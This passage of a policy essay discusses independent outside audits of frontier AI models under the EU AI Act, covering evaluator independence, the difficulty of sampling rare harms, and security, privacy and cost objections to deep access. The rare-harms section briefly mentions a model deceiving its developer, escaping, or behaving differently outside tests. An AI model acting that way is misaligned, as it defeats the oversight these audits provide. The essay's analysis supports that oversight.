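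The Dutch approach also applies more directly when outsiders already have evidence of harm. After a model has attacked another company's computers, it is fair to expect the developer to explain what went wrong and show that its fix works, because the developer, unlike the victim, has the logs and can repeat the conditions.

### An auditor the company did not choose

Employers in New York choose and pay their own bias auditors, and the Indian pollution experiment suggests why that is a problem. Frontier developers normally choose their own evaluators too. METR, a non-profit evaluator, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication, because METR had received sensitive information. Readers cannot rule out for themselves that OpenAI changed METR's findings, though the approval requirement doesn't show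 that it did.

The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The Commission presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and their suggestions included changes to how the system would score financial independence.

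The Commission can also appoint its own experts, in which case the developer can only raise concerns. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with that developer, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against many of the people who know most about frontier models, since they gained their experience by working with the companies. The rule does not exclude them automatically, which is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

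The industry has an interest in making that point, but the shortage is real, and it weakens the code of practice, which exempts companies that cannot find an evaluator. The think tank interface proposed requiring outside assessments by default and allowing an exemption only after a four-week search had failed. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. This would give new organisations reliable demand and so a reason to enter the field. A regulator could also assign accredited evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators from a common fund, as in the Indian experiment.

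### Harms that leave no records

The discrimination cases are a poor guide to harms that are very rare or have not happened yet. A regulator can detect a three-point gap in loan approvals with about 4,200 applicants per group, because every application adds evidence. Suppose instead that a frontier model gives someone dangerous help once in every million conversations. If people have 100 million conversations with it a day, this happens about 100 times daily. But an auditor who tests 10,000 randomly chosen conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing it even once:

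1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

Raising the chance of finding the failure to 95% would take about 3 million conversations. Auditors therefore choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, which finds failures much faster, but they can no longer tell from the results how often the failure happens in ordinary use. If the danger is that a future model will deceive its developer or escape, there may be no past cases to count. An evaluator then has to argue from what the model can do in an artificial test, and the model may behave differently outside it.

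Some harms from frontier models do leave records, including wrong answers about voting, biased hiring recommendations and break-ins during tests. A regulator can use most of the methods from the discrimination cases for these harms. When the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, it was asking for outcome data.

The legal standard is also less settled. The four-fifths rule is crude, but a lender knows roughly what ratio will attract attention. The code of practice leaves each developer to define how much systemic risk it will accept. An outside auditor can usefully check whether a company kept to its own limit, but that doesn't show the limit was strict enough. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how much accuracy the lender should give up, even though they were arguing about measured losses of a few points. A dispute about an acceptable chance of catastrophe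 would be harder to resolve. Regulators should at least make developers set their limits before the tests, when nobody knows which side the results will favour.

### Objections to deep access

Security is the most serious objection. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. An evaluator learns which prompts defeat the filters, and might leak them or use an unrestricted model for an attack. A bank that shows its loan files to a regulator takes a much smaller risk.

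Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can study a model's internals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also recommend temporary accounts, personnel checks, supervised rooms for reading documents and access limited to what each evaluator needs. Because other industries routinely use such measures, they conclude that the measures can likely contain the risk. This is persuasive for most tests, but few of those industries guard anything as easy to copy and as dangerous to lose as model weights. A developer could reasonably refuse to give a small evaluator a copy of the weights, but that doesn't justify refusing access through the controlled interface.

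Charnock and colleagues want a record of who connected to the developer's systems during an audit and what they did there, which would help catch a dishonest evaluator. But a company that can follow an audit in real time may prepare for it, as Meta did when it tracked Japanese regulators' searches for scam ads. The July regulation allows the Commission to make developers switch off any logging of its tests. It might be better for the Commission or another third party to keep the log and open it only if someone suspects misuse.

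Outside audits can also expose trade secrets. An evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's design from the probabilities the model gives to possible words, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them. The AI Act binds the Commission's experts to confidentiality, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. These safeguards should be enough for most information, since lenders and advertising platforms have long had secrets to protect and regulators have still examined them. A company could also prove some facts about its model cryptographically, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

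Privacy matters most when auditors want records of real use. People tell chatbots about their health, families and work, so these conversations are more sensitive than the totals that Meta gave Guidehouse. An auditor can often avoid reading them. For example, it could write its own questions to measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers about voting. Otherwise, it could run its own analysis on the developer's servers and take away only the counts, after checking a small sample with the names removed. Removing names does not always hide who is speaking, so the auditor should need a specific reason to read whole conversations.

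Deep access also takes money and, above all, time. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations that last more than 20 working days, which could delay a release by a month while competitors go ahead. Developers also need staff to set up secure access and answer questions. The fee is a weaker objection, because Upstart, a much smaller company than the leading AI developers, agreed to pay its monitor up to $1.75 million. Charnock and colleagues would reserve the deepest access for cases such as a step-change in a model's abilities, so a minor update would need only a quick test. If every developer had to allow the same time for a comparable model, none would fall behind its competitors by cooperating.

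Regulators have limited resources too. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, and Pisonero Hernández gives a similar figure for AI safety staff in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They have sent questions to more than 30 companies. New York City's experience with its bias audit law suggests what happens when an agency gets a new duty without enough people who understand the technology. The Commission has the right to ask for employee-level access to any general-purpose model it evaluates, but it will need many more skilled evaluators to use that right on more than a few models a year.
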